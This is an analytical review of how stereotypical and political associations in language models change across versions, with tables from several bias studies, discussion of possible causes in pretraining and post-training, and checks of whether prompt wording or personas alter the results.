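A fair test across versions needs identical prompts and a record of the exact release tested, because a name such as GPT-4o covers several dated releases. It also needs repeated runs of each version, to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. The models should be similar in size, since large and small models from one generation can differ a great deal. They should also use the same reasoning setting, because Apsel and Jones found that some models make fewer stereotypical pairings when they reason first. None of the following studies meets all of these conditions.

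### Capitalists, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Bali and colleagues chose four models from each company to cover a range of sizes, not to test change over time. But every model received the same scenarios, so the scores can be put in order of release. The table does this for the lowest-scoring group on each of the five attributes, using each company's main series.

| Group | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick |
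|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalists | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| AI sceptics | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Immigrants | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Overweight or obese | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Diploma or lower | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.34 |

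The association for capitalists kept the same direction in all three series. All twelve models in the study, including the smaller ones, also ranked socialists first, communists second and capitalists last. The association for capitalists weakened in each of the series shown, by far the most in OpenAI's, where GPT-5's score is half of GPT-4's.

GPT-4 is a poor baseline, though, because it is unclear how Bali and colleagues scored its "unknown" answers on political ideology. GPT-4o is a safer one, and between it and GPT-5 the score moved 0.14 closer to zero, shrinking by about two-fifths. The score for socialists fell from +0.21 to +0.14, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.54 to 0.33.

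The published scores have no error ranges, but the design sets a rough limit on what chance could do. With three groups, the score for one pair of scenarios can't go beyond 0.62 in either direction, and each model's published score averages 433 pairs. If the pairs behave like independent draws, the 95% margin on a difference between two models is at most about:

1.96 × √2 × 0.62 / √433 ≈ 0.08

The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is well outside this margin, so it is clearly more than noise. The other three drops for capitalists (GPT-4 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, and Llama 3.1 to Llama 4) are all 0.05, which is inside the margin. They may still be real, since the true margin is probably narrower. This calculation doesn't measure how the scores would change with a different prompt.

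Model size also complicates comparisons between versions. Within Llama 3.1, the score for capitalists ranges from −0.30 for the smallest model to −0.41 for the largest, which is more than the difference between Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each word, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. Bali and colleagues write that bias about political ideology gets stronger with size in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and the claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 having the weakest scores of the four.

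Google's cheaper series, Flash-Lite, is a useful check because both models compared have the same role in the product range. Capitalists scored −0.27 in both version 2.0 and version 2.5, while socialists rose from +0.16 to +0.27. The political gap therefore widened in Flash-Lite, whereas it narrowed very slightly in Flash between the same two versions.

GPT-5 also normally reasons before it answers, unlike GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so some of its improvement may come from that reasoning rather than from a change in what it has learned about capitalists. Every model had to explain its ratings before giving them, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Running GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting would help to separate the two explanations.

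### Other groups moved differently

All five associations in the table weakened between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, but by very different amounts. The link between immigrants and bad conduct vanished, and the one for AI sceptics nearly did. The political association, with capitalists, weakened least, losing only about a seventh of its size. Because the declines were so uneven, greater caution about groups in general may not fully explain them.

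Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, by contrast, the negative score for AI sceptics more than doubled in size, while the score for capitalists fell. GPT-4o's score for sceptics is uncertain, because the shares in the paper's appendix imply that it was slightly positive. If the appendix is correct, the score changed from positive to negative between the two versions. Either way, GPT-5 looks worse on this attribute than its predecessor. Four older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, have lower scores for sceptics than GPT-5 in the paper's table, although Bali and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the worst model in the study.

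AI sceptics scored far below AI adopters in Gemini 2.0 Flash (−0.33 against +0.17), but adopters scored lowest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, at −0.14. For each of political ideology, weight and schooling, the same group ranked lowest in all twelve models.

Meta's models show little sign of improvement. Llama 4 Maverick's scores are slightly further from zero than Llama 3.1 405B's for immigrants, overweight people and people with little schooling, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

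For immigrants, the score depended more on which model within a generation was tested than on the version. GPT-4o scored 0.00, while GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model that OpenAI released two months later, scored −0.28. In the main series, no bias against immigrants appeared or disappeared between versions, but comparing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4 would suggest that OpenAI had introduced one, and comparing it with GPT-5 would suggest that OpenAI had removed it.

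Bali and colleagues also checked whether models agree about individual scenarios. For each group, they compared the models' lists of scores across the whole dataset using cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists are proportional to each other. Nearly all the models had very similar scores for capitalists and socialists, and less similar scores for communists. This suggests that later versions attach the capitalist label to much the same acts as earlier versions. But cosine similarity overstates the agreement, because two lists of mostly negative numbers will look fairly similar even if their highs and lows fall on different scenarios. A correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, would be a stricter check.

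### Invented people, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

*When LLMs Imagine People*, a much larger comparison by Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) of the travel technology company Amadeus, found associations growing stronger over the same period in which GPT-5's score for capitalists fell. Its Persona Brainstorm Audit measures how closely a model ties a character's identity to social class, education, occupation and interests. The audit doesn't cover moral traits or political groups, so it bears on whether associations in general fade with new versions, but only indirectly on the link between capitalists and dishonesty.

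The researchers prompted twelve models, nine from OpenAI and three from the French company Mistral, to write 20 "diverse user profiles" at a time. Each profile had a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education level, occupation and main interest. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 10,000 profiles from each model, or 120,000 in total. They then used GPT-5 to merge different wordings into common categories, so that "secondary school" became "high school", and people checked the result.

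Crossing the four identity facts with the four social ones gives 16 combinations, such as gender with occupation. For each, the researchers calculated Cramér's V, a standard measure of how strongly two sets of categories are associated:

V = √[χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1))]

Here n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories for the two facts being compared. The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two facts were unrelated. V is 0 when knowing a character's gender doesn't help to guess the occupation, and 1 when the association is as strong as possible.

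In an invented example, four ethnic groups of 300 characters each are divided among four jobs. If ethnicity made no difference, each group would have 75 characters in each job. If instead each group had 120 characters in one job, a different one for each group, and 60 in each of the other three, each group would contribute 45²/75 + 3 × 15²/75, or 36, to χ², for a total of 144. V would then be √[144 / (1,200 × 3)], or 0.2.

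By the usual conventions for effect sizes, a V of 0.2 is a stronger association in a large table than in a small one, so the researchers rescale each score against the thresholds for a table of its size. On the normalised scale, scores up to 0.33 are small, up to 0.66 medium, up to 1 high, and above 1 very high. In the invented case, the threshold for "very high" is a V of 0.29, so a V of 0.2 becomes roughly 0.7, which counts as high. A high score can therefore mean that 40% of a group's members have its favoured job and 20% have each of the other three.

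The table shows the averages for OpenAI's main series. Each of the middle columns averages the published scores for class, education, occupation and interest.

| Model | Name | Gender | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation | All 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
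| GPT-4.1 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The associations weakened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then strengthened, and were stronger in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the averages for ethnicity and sexual orientation rose by more than half, and the average for names rose by almost half. The average for gender barely changed after GPT-4o. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be due to chance, but both scored significantly lower than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

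Those significance tests treat the 16 combinations as separate pieces of evidence, but all of them come from the same characters, so the results look more certain than they are. The scores seem stable, though. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the GPT-5 and Mistral models with between 5,000 and 20,000 characters, 10 of the 16 combinations stayed in the same severity band throughout.

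As in Bali and colleagues' data, scores also differed between model sizes. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, averaged 0.71, about the same as GPT-4. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.92. In the GPT-4.1 family, however, the largest model scored lowest (0.84), and the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.97, the highest of all twelve models. Switching an application from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore have changed the average score a lot, but switching it to GPT-5 nano would have barely changed it.

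Cramér's V measures the size of an association but not its direction, so a stereotype and its exact opposite get the same score. This limits what the audit can show about persistence. For example, the association between sexual orientation and occupation got stronger from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but part of it reversed. Across GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models, an average of 3.7% of lesbian characters worked in IT and software, compared with 9.5% of gay characters. In GPT-5, the shares were 22% and 16%.

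Other associations kept the same direction. In nearly all twelve models, lesbian, gay and bisexual characters clustered in creative and design jobs and seldom worked as engineers.

A high score may also reflect repetition. If a model keeps generating near-copies of the same few characters, such as a doctor called Aisha and a chef called Marco, then name, ethnicity and occupation will be closely tied even if the model would write a chef called Aisha when asked. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the near-copies remain. The problem is probably worst for names, which have the highest scores, but it could affect every column. The request for "diverse" profiles may add to the repetition if newer models respond with a standard set of contrasting characters.

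Cao and colleagues conclude that developers and users should treat each upgrade as a possible source of new bias and test for it before and after release. Bali and colleagues' scores support that advice, even though the two studies found different trends. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average association in the audit rose by 40%, while the score for capitalists fell by about as much. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast shows that one kind of association can't be used to predict how another will change.

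### Questions about groups and decisions in character

The best-known claim about model versions is that biases are less visible in newer models but still present. Li, Shirado and Das (2025) make this case in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, which covers four generations of OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They looked at gender, race and political ideology in each of four situations, giving twelve cases: whether to evacuate before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about an opposing candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

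In the explicit bias test, the model read a description of a situation and a decision, then chose which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. In the implicit bias test, the model first wrote a character from a given group, including how that person would tend to behave in the situation, and then made the decision as that character. It did this for 100 characters per group. Both tests measure bias as the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. For example, if 90% of female characters evacuate, 70% of non-binary ones and 50% of male ones, the gap is 0.40.

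| Model | Explicit: cases with significant bias | Explicit: average gap | Implicit: cases with significant bias | Implicit: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.81 | 2 of 12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 of 12 | 0.74 | 10 of 12 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 of 12 | 0.00 | 9 of 12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 0.08 | 11 of 12 | 0.55 |

Explicit bias fell sharply, and the only case left in GPT-4o was political. The model chose a liberal for the protest in all 500 runs.

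Li and colleagues also conclude that implicit bias increased as the models advanced, but the average gap grew only between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It hardly changed after that, so the bias persisted across the last three models rather than increased. Even the first increase is doubtful, because most of GPT-3's characters made the same decision whatever their group or background. A model that can't stay in character will look unbiased on this test, so GPT-3's low score is weak evidence of what it associated with the groups, especially as it showed explicit bias in all twelve cases.

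Some gaps in the later models were very large. With GPT-4o, 198 of 200 conservative characters chose to be plumbers, while 124 of 200 liberal ones chose to be astronauts. Almost all the conservative characters' explanations mentioned family or community. GPT-4o got the direction right in all six differences that could be compared with published research on real people, such as women evacuating more often than men. This resembles the pattern for moral foundations, where models mostly get the direction of group differences right but exaggerate their size.

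The implicit results don't strictly measure default associations, because the prompt names the group and asks the model to play one of its members. This is closer to the persona prompts that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used. Most of the decisions also have little to do with morality, although obeying the authorities and spreading damaging stories about an opponent come close to being moral choices.

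The explicit test used by Li and colleagues is the more revealing comparison with Bali and colleagues, since both studies describe what someone did and ask about the person's group. GPT-4o showed almost no bias in Li and colleagues' test but scored −0.33 for capitalists in Bali and colleagues' study. The different groups and acts could explain this, but so could the answer format. Li and colleagues offered "unknown" as an answer and excluded those answers from the measure, so a model that always chose it would score zero. Bali and colleagues asked for a rating for every group. A fall in explicit bias between versions may therefore mean that the later model more often declines to guess but still has the association.

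Declining to answer is still an improvement for someone who asks the question directly. It helps less in applications that require an answer, such as a program that sorts people into categories and has no "unknown" option.

### Older and newer open models

*AfriStereo* extends the comparison to stereotypes that American and European tests leave out. Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 107 volunteers in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal and collected 1,163 stereotypes about gender, age, profession, ethnicity and religion. A few, such as "lawyers are liars" and "men are cheaters", directly concern moral conduct.

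The researchers paired each statement with its opposite, for example "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring", and calculated each sentence's probability under the model. The score is the share of pairs in which the stereotype was more probable, so 0.5 means no overall preference. This works only for models whose probabilities are available, and the researchers used eleven open ones with at most 7 billion parameters.

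The general-purpose models from 2019 to 2022 scored between 0.63 and 0.71. The five from 2023 and 2024 scored between 0.70 and 0.78, with Llama 3.2 3B the highest. Two older models trained on specialised text, one biomedical and one financial, scored 0.55 and 0.50. Leaving them out halves the difference between the older and newer averages, from about 0.10 to 0.05, so the apparent worsening depends partly on which older models are included.

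In the study, small open models from 2024 were no less prone to these stereotypes than those from 2019. But the study doesn't compare successive versions from one series, so it can't show what happens when a developer updates a model. The closest pair, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, had identical scores, but they are two sizes of the same release.

Some of the apparent preference for stereotypes may be a preference for short, ordinary sentences. Where no natural opposite existed, Le Beux and colleagues added "not", as in "Maasai are not warriors". Longer sentences and sentences with unusual words such as "uncaring" are usually less probable, whichever group they describe. Testing the same pairs with a group that has no such stereotype would show how much this affects the results.

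### What developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published political bias tests, but these tests measure how a model answers political questions, not the traits it associates with political groups.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower, meaning less biased, than GPT-4o and o3. The models showed the most bias on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal questions led to more bias than strongly conservative ones.

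This test gives each version identical prompts, which makes it one of the better-designed tests in that respect, although GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as its predecessors'. But the five faults it scores all concern the model's own political lean or its treatment of the user. For example, one of the charged questions is why conservatives "weaponize" family values, and a model that went along with this would lose marks for amplifying the user's view. The test includes no neutral question about how honest or caring conservatives are, so GPT-5 could keep every association in Bali and colleagues' study and still get a perfect score.

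Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. These are the results for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
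|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

All six models date from 2025, so the published scores compare companies rather than versions. Claude, Grok and Llama also ran with their system prompts (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably affect the result. The grading is fairly reliable, since GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

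Bali and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and GPT-5 did better in both studies. Two models are far too few to show that models that answer more even-handedly have weaker associations. A model could write equally good essays for both parties while still associating one party's members less strongly with honesty.

Anthropic has continued this kind of testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes sections on political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark measures beliefs about groups by checking whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it has too little information to answer. Its categories include race, gender, religion and age, but not political ideology.

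The benchmark is also a poor measure of associations that a model doesn't state. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-4 scored very well on it but still paired words stereotypically. Like the explicit questions in Li and colleagues' study, the benchmark gives a model credit for declining to guess.

Anthropic's overall assessments of recent updates are too broad to show a trend in bias. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on a group of tests covering bias, child safety and user wellbeing. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 had generally done as well as Opus 4.7 or better on a similar group. The bias results could have changed even if the overall results stayed steady.

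Le Jeune and colleagues' story study covers models from 2026 and found that they still linked political labels to unrequested traits, such as being retired. But it can't replace a test of honesty or kindness, because Bali and colleagues' scores show that the same update can affect two associations very differently.

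## Why would an association carry over into a new model?

When an update reuses an existing pretrained model, it is unsurprising if old associations survive. But a new generation usually starts with fresh pretraining, so any association that carries over has to be learned again. The evidence points mainly to the training text, which changes little between generations, and to post-training, which can change a model's answers more than the associations it has learned. Text written by older models and the ratings used in post-training may also contribute, but the evidence for them is thin. Hardly any of this research concerns moral conduct, so most of it applies to groups such as capitalists or conservatives only by analogy.

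### Similar text, learned again

If writers put "capitalist" near "greedy" more often than near "generous", every model that learns from their text could pick up the link independently. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled training documents for three open models whose data don't overlap, and had two language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

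| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 7B | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 7B | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
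| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 7B | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Most documents were neutral, but the political ones leaned left in every dataset. The true skew may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning pieces than right-leaning ones in a check on news articles.

The text in the pretraining datasets also expressed similar positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. Those positions correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' own, and the match was already present in most base models, which have had no post-training. This fits the idea that models learn similar things from separate collections of text, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the models' positions. There were only eight issues, and because the datasets resemble one another, a model's answers might correlate almost as well with text it wasn't trained on.

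The study also measures models' political lean, not the traits they associate with groups. Left-leaning text may well contain more criticism of capitalists, but Ceron and colleagues did not count which words appear near group names. That count would be a more direct test, and anyone could do it because the datasets are open.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives stronger, experimental evidence that pretraining matters. The researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, using three random seeds. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, one of which was stereotyping. The scores grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction set, the opposite of what we would expect if the instructions caused the biases. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral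 7B that other developers had trained gave the same result.

However, the biases were not always visible before post-training. On one measure of the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero, but after their original instruction training OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden disposition, which later training brings out. A near-zero score in a base model may therefore be a poor guide to bias in its post-trained version. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the experiment can't show that their pretraining text caused the difference in their biases.

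### Moral concepts before and after post-training

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks inside seven base models and their seven post-trained versions, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Its method has five steps:

1. The researchers collected over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation, and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms. GPT-5 mini wrote most of them, and human experts checked them.
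2. They fed each scenario to a model and recorded its activations at the last token, in every layer (a stage of the model's processing).
3. They subtracted the average activations for social norms from the average for a foundation, which gave that foundation's direction.
4. They fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and calculated how far each post fell along the direction.
5. They measured how well these positions separated moral posts from those about social norms:

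separation = W₁ / σ

W₁ is the average distance one set of positions would have to move to match the other, and σ is the typical spread within a set.

All five foundations were distinguishable in all seven base models, with separations from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the clearest (median 0.39) and loyalty the least clear (median 0.24). These separations are modest: in the best base model, Qwen2.5 7B, a moral post ranked above a social-norm post about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The results also come from whichever layer separated the posts best, which inflates them.

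Post-training changed the separations in different directions across models. It raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for purity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, lowered it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B by 0.09 to 0.34, and changed it by no more than 0.14 for any foundation in Llama 3.1 70B. So the moral concepts come from pretraining, and each developer's post-training then makes them more or less distinct.

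To check that the directions affect answers, the researchers added them to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, scores rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. They then steered the models from authority towards care and asked for their political views on a seven-point scale. The answers of all three Qwen2.5 base models became more liberal, while those of their post-trained versions did not change.

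We would expect this if post-training had taught Qwen to keep its stated politics fixed even when its moral concepts changed. But the shift in the base models was small, at most about 0.14 points for the strongest push that left general ability intact. No version of Llama moved in the liberal direction, before or after post-training. The question was also about the model's own views. A closer test of group associations would be to feed in sentences about socialists and capitalists and measure where they fall along these directions before and after post-training.

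### Hiding a link or removing it

The best-known evidence that post-training can hide an association is about race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, many of them matched pairs with the same meaning. These prompts never mentioned race. They measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer, and separately asked the models about African Americans by name.

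They then compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of stereotypes when the prompt names the group | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Favourability when the prompt names the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Strength of stereotypes from dialect alone | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Favourability from dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

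The models' answers improved significantly when prompts named African Americans, but did not change significantly when prompts used dialect instead. The dialect associations also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62% of the time when it was in standard English.

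Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out and train against open racism because they know about it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a moderate change in the dialect results. The two models may also differ in more than human feedback. If the explanation is right, an association with the word "conservative" could fade while an association with a conservative writing style remained.

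Later comparisons of base and post-trained models are more mixed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training generally raised the expertise scores of demographic groups but left their ranking much the same, although it measured competence rather than morality. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) ran the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering on Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. When a question gave too little information to answer, the post-trained versions were less biased than the base versions but still not neutral. In survey-style experiments, however, the study found reversed biases. After post-training, a model can therefore still show a stereotype on one test but the opposite preference on another.

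*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. On fill-in-the-blank questions about political parties and ideologies, the models refused 13.5% of the time when the description was negative and 3.5% when it was positive. Across all the kinds of group tested, they nearly always chose the stereotypical option when they answered. A model that refuses to call one group criminal can therefore still rank it below a rival by calling the rival respected.

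The paper's broader claim is that models avoid stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones, but its results don't support this well. GPT-5.4 mini chose the stereotype in 100% of the decisions it answered on an obvious test and in only 57% of sentence completions, which are a subtler test. The study also didn't test any base models, so it can't show that post-training caused either result.

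### Text written by older models

Web pages now contain a great deal of text from chatbots, and developers also use older models to write training examples. A new model could learn an association from either source even if human writers had stopped making it.

The political skew in training text, at least, doesn't depend on text written by chatbots. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and it had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. The much newer Dolma 3 had one of the lowest ratios.

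In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, one of the instruction sets for Llama 2 and Mistral was ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, yet the models' biases still followed their pretraining. This is evidence against the idea that models pick up associations from model-written text during post-training, but it is weak because the other set, Tulu 2, also includes text from OpenAI's models. A better test would pretrain two small models on the same data, with the model-written text removed for one of them.

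### The people and models that rate answers

In post-training, people often compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters find a stereotyped description of Republicans more convincing, this process could strengthen the stereotype in the main model.

The comparison of Llama 2 70B with its base version by Jeoung and colleagues is consistent with this. Across the ten policy questions, their published averages give these gaps between the parties:

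| Source | Average gap between Republicans and Democrats |
|---|---|
| Voters' own positions | 1.07 points |
| Base model | 1.64 points |
| Model trained on human feedback | 2.14 points |

About half of the exaggeration was therefore present before the feedback. But the base model's answers were erratic. For example, it placed Republicans to the left of Democrats on urban unrest. Part of the increase after feedback may mean only that the trained model understood the questions better. Jeoung and colleagues suggest that the raters' mental shortcuts may have carried over to the model, or that the preference data were too simple, but they did not examine those data.

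Reward models can have biases of their own. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares how five of them score stereotyped sentences and sentences that reverse the stereotype. On this comparison, four had negative scores, from −0.04 to −0.21, while InternLM2-7B had a positive score of +0.37. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore push the same base model towards a stereotype or away from it.

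### Steady persistence or sudden change

Each cause predicts a different pattern across versions.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training text | Slow change, much the same at every company | The link weakens when developers filter the text |
| Post-training that hides links | Sudden drops for the groups that developers target | Direct questions improve but indirect tests don't |
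| Text from older models | Slow change, with one company's quirks spreading to others | The link weakens without model-written text |
| Raters and reward models | Sudden change when a developer replaces them | The link follows the reward model |

The link between capitalists and unethical acts seems most likely to come from shared training text, since it appeared in models from three companies and changed slowly in most series. The link for immigrants, which disappeared between two versions of Gemini Flash, seems more likely to reflect post-training or a new reward model. Either explanation could fit GPT-5's weaker score for capitalists.

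Extending the swap that Itzhak and colleagues used would separate most of these causes. Researchers could train all eight combinations of two base models, two sets of example answers and two reward models. They would train each combination with three random seeds, making 24 models, because bias scores in the original experiment varied somewhat from seed to seed. Each model would then rate Bali and colleagues' scenarios and write stories about socialists and capitalists at work. If the association depended on the base model in both tasks, pretraining would be the main cause. If the ratings depended on the post-training but the stories depended on the base model, post-training would be hiding the association.

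Researchers could take a first step without training any new models. OLMo 3 is available as a base model and after successive stages of post-training, so they could run the same scenarios at each stage and see where the association appears, weakens or reverses. They would need to compare the probabilities the model gives to each group's name, because a base model often fails to follow instructions and could look unbiased for that reason alone.

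## Do the associations survive a change of prompt?

Rewording a prompt can change the size of an association considerably, but the few checks so far suggest that its direction usually stays the same. Telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican has a much stronger effect and can reverse its political answers. Switching the prompt's language mostly weakens a model's political lean. Instructions to avoid stereotypes may work less well than some published scores suggest. Hardly any of these tests cover the link between capitalists and dishonest acts, and most used models from 2023 to 2025.

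### Rewording and reordering

Besides shuffling the order of the groups, Bali and colleagues tried three prompt templates on a sample of the data. They cite this as evidence that their findings generalize, but the main text has no figures for how far the scores moved.

The answer options may matter more than the wording, since GPT-4o showed far less explicit bias when Li and colleagues let it answer "unknown". Testing new templates would not reveal this effect if all of them required a rating.

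Jeoung and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They asked GPT-4 to place the American parties on the election questions ten times at each of four temperatures, from 0 to 2. The typical variation between runs rose from zero to 11% of the average answer, but the average error barely changed for either party, so random sampling doesn't explain the exaggeration. But a model that answers one wording very consistently can still answer another very differently, as GPT-4o did when Kashif and Patel flipped their rating scale.

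Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of checks in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, though they measured a model's own political lean rather than its beliefs about groups. They gave GPT-4o six statements that Democrats tend to support and six that Republicans tend to support, 100 times each, and scored its agreement from −3 to +3. Its agreement averaged +2.43 on the Democratic statements and −1.53 on the Republican ones. The lean remained when they told the model that it was "a human" or a political independent, and when they assigned it both party identities at once, in either order.

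### Personas

A single party identity had a much larger effect on GPT-4o.

| Identity in the prompt | Democratic statements | Republican statements | Democratic minus Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.43 | −1.53 | +3.96 |
| Democrat | +2.84 | −2.54 | +5.38 |
| Republican | −0.54 | +0.90 | −1.44 |

Giving the model a Republican identity raised its agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered its agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. Dong and colleagues call the rise ingroup bias and the fall outgroup bias, and conclude that the outgroup bias was at least as strong as the ingroup bias.

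"Outgroup bias" is a strong name for this result. The Democratic statements include the claims that corporations need environmental regulation and that possessing marijuana for personal use shouldn't be a crime, and someone can reject both without any ill will towards Democrats. The prompt also supplied part of the answer by describing the model as a Republican who believed in fewer government services and the free market. When the researchers used only the party label or only the description, the pattern remained but was much weaker.

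They also recommend the Republican identity to reduce bias, because it cuts the gap between the two sets of statements from 3.96 to 1.44. They compare only the size of the gap, but its direction also changed. GPT-4o went from a large Democratic lean to a smaller Republican one.

The ratio of outgroup bias to ingroup bias is not very stable either. *I Am Not Them* (2024), which covered six languages, reports that outgroup bias was on average three times as large as ingroup bias. In the GPT-4o results, the ratio is 1.2 for the Republican identity and about 2.5 for the Democratic one. The second figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that it had little room to agree more. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2026) describe the two biases as equally strong and still recommend adopting the disfavoured identity.

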